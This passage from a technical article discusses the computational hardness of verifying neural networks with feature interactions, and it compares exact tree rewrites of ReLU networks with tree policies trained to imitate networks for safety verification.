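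The loss of accuracy varies with the data. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments on nine benchmarks, networks with interactions were much more accurate than standard additive ones. Adding a few interactions often helps. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023), adding ten selected pairs of features almost always improved results on tasks that predict a number. Choosing the pairs matters because including every pair would require a separate function for each, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) points out. Webspam, which has 254 features, would need 32,131 functions.

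However, interactions between inputs make verification NP-hard again, even under L∞ budgets. In the hard one-layer networks of Sälzer and Lange, each term of the score reads at most three inputs, so those networks are additive models with three-way interactions. Two-way interactions are also enough to make verification NP-hard. Given a set of two-literal clauses, it is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least a given number of them (MAX-2-SAT). The same kind of network can encode this problem if the terms that penalise values between 0 and 1 have a large enough weight.

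Refaeli and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations. With interactions of a fixed size, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is as hard as for general networks, and probably harder than any problem in NP. They illustrate the cause with two functions that share x₂, which can be 0 or 1, while the other inputs stay fixed:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First function | −2 | 3 |
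| Second function | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The total is always 1. Checking the functions separately gives −2 for each, or −4 in total, because the two checks can use different values of x₂.

They found two ways to make the problem easier. One is to accept the separate values, which gives valid explanations that may be larger than necessary. The equivalent for robustness would be an incomplete verifier. The other way is to limit how much the groups of interacting features overlap, which keeps the explanations exact.

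Large-spread trees avoid this choice. A tree can test several features, so it can represent interactions, and different trees can use the same feature if their thresholds for it are far enough apart. Subnetworks that each read a separate group of inputs can represent interactions within a group but not between groups. They resemble the ensembles that Calzavara and colleagues trained on separate groups of features.

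### Rewriting a network as a tree

Another approach is to replace the network with a tree. In 2022, Caglar Aytekin showed that any ReLU network can be converted into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. The tree tests one neuron at a time to see whether its sum is positive. Each path to a leaf fixes which neurons are on, which makes the output a linear function of the input, and the leaf stores that function.

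The two-neuron network described earlier computes the score 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its tree first tests whether x > 0 and then whether −x > 0. Three of the leaves hold 1.5 − x for positive x, 1.5 + x for negative x, and 1.5 for x = 0. No input reaches the fourth leaf, where both neurons would be on.

Rewriting a network as a tree doesn't make it easier to verify. A network with N neurons can need a tree with up to 2ᴺ leaves. Many of these leaves are unreachable, but the number of reachable ones can still be exponential. Each test also uses a weighted sum of inputs instead of one feature, so the leaves are no longer boxes, and the verifier has to solve a linear program for each. The full tree lists every case that branch and bound might have to consider, including those outside the budget.

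Training a small tree of this kind from the start would avoid the exponential size. If every test is a linear function of the inputs, verification needs only one linear program per leaf, so it takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. Some researchers instead use a neural network for each test. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), certain models of this kind outperform boosted trees on tabular data but are harder to interpret. They are also not easy to verify in general, because checking a single test can mean verifying a network.

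An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so its leaves are boxes. It can only approximate a network, because it has to follow a slanted boundary in steps. With ten steps per feature, following the boundary takes about 10 boxes for two features and about a billion for ten features. An ensemble can need far fewer splits because it adds up many small trees, but then the trees interact.

Trees can also describe a network without replacing it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses randomised trees to find boxes of inputs for which a network's output has a given property. Finding these inputs exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, so the method learns from samples. It can help with networks that exact verifiers can't handle, but its guarantees are weaker than a proof because they carry a small probability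 of error.

### Training trees to imitate a network

A tree can be useful without reproducing a network everywhere. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy (a network that chooses actions). The method runs the tree, records the states it reaches and the action the network would take in each, and trains a new tree on this data. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. They proved that the resulting tree never loses a simple game based on Pong.

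In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended the idea to ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program checks whether a policy can reach an unsafe state from any allowed starting state. It groups states by which of a list of conditions they satisfy, then uses a solver to check whether the policy can move from one group to another. If no path through the groups leads to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If there is such a path but no real sequence of actions follows it, the program adds conditions and repeats the check.

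The tasks included stacking blocks, transporting packages and steering a robot around obstacles. One task, based on an Airbus application, was to deliver aircraft parts to a factory in the right order without filling every storage rack. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees with depths of 4 to 15. For all tasks except steering the robot, the training data came from running the neural policy from 5,000 random starting states.

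In almost all cases, the trees chose nearly the same actions as the network and reached the goal as often, except on the Airbus task, where good tree policies were sometimes hard to train. Verification was faster for the trees in every comparison but one, often by orders of magnitude. Several tree policies were proved safe, some within seconds, while verification of the network they imitated timed out after 12 hours.

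The tree ensembles in these results were ordinary ones, so the large-spread condition doesn't explain the results. Jain and colleagues checked the ensembles with Veritas, a solver designed for trees, which has no polynomial bound. They used Marabou for the neural policies, so the difference in speed reflects the solvers as well as the models. The choice of solver clearly matters, since two general-purpose solvers run on the same tree policies were at least ten times slower than Veritas on every problem except the smallest block-stacking ones.

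A proof for the trees also doesn't apply to the network. In the robot experiment, one neural policy could drive the robot into a wall, but the trees that imitated it were safe because they turned the robot at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the trees instead of the network.

Testing one feature at a time also makes some properties awkward to state. Veritas accepts only a separate range for each variable, so Jain and colleagues turned other conditions into extra trees that impose a large penalty when an input breaks the condition. For whole numbers, each combination of values that breaks the condition needs its own tree, so y − x = 3 needs 93 extra trees when x and y range from 0 to 9. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, though conditions in these tasks usually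 have few.

### The case for and against a network version

The best reason for optimism is that hardly anyone seems to have tried. Researchers discovered the large-spread condition seven years after a conference paper proved that verifying tree ensembles is NP-hard. Additive networks are provably easy to verify with any number of inputs, at least under L∞ budgets. Many designs lie between additive and dense networks, and one way to explore them is to limit how groups of inputs overlap. The Relusplitter rewrites suggest that an accurate network may not need a form that is hard to verify.

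One argument against the tree result carrying over to neural networks is that the trees needed very little change. An ordinary forest already has one-feature tests, constant outputs in its leaves and a single vote, so Calzavara and colleagues only had to space out the thresholds. A dense network would have to lose its weighted sums over all inputs, its depth, or both, and these features let networks combine thousands of pixels into a useful description of an image. Lattice networks keep the weighted sums, but their polynomial bound requires a fixed number of inputs, and binarised and logic-gate networks have no such bound.

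Putting trees on top of a network doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an ordinary network turns an image into 100 features and a large-spread ensemble classifies them. The ensemble is easy to verify for a box of feature values, but the attacker changes pixels. A verifier has to analyse the network to find out which feature values those changes can produce. It could compute a box that contains them all, but the box might be too large to prove anything, and the verifier would no longer be complete.

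The objection matters much less for tabular data, because trees often do at least as well as networks there and nobody needs a network version. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar hypothesis for policies, which they say needs much more work: where full verification is feasible at all, trees may often balance quality and ease of verification better than networks. For images, a convincing network version would need a polynomial bound that holds for thousands of inputs, as well as standard and certified accuracy close to that of certified training. No published design appears to have achieved both.
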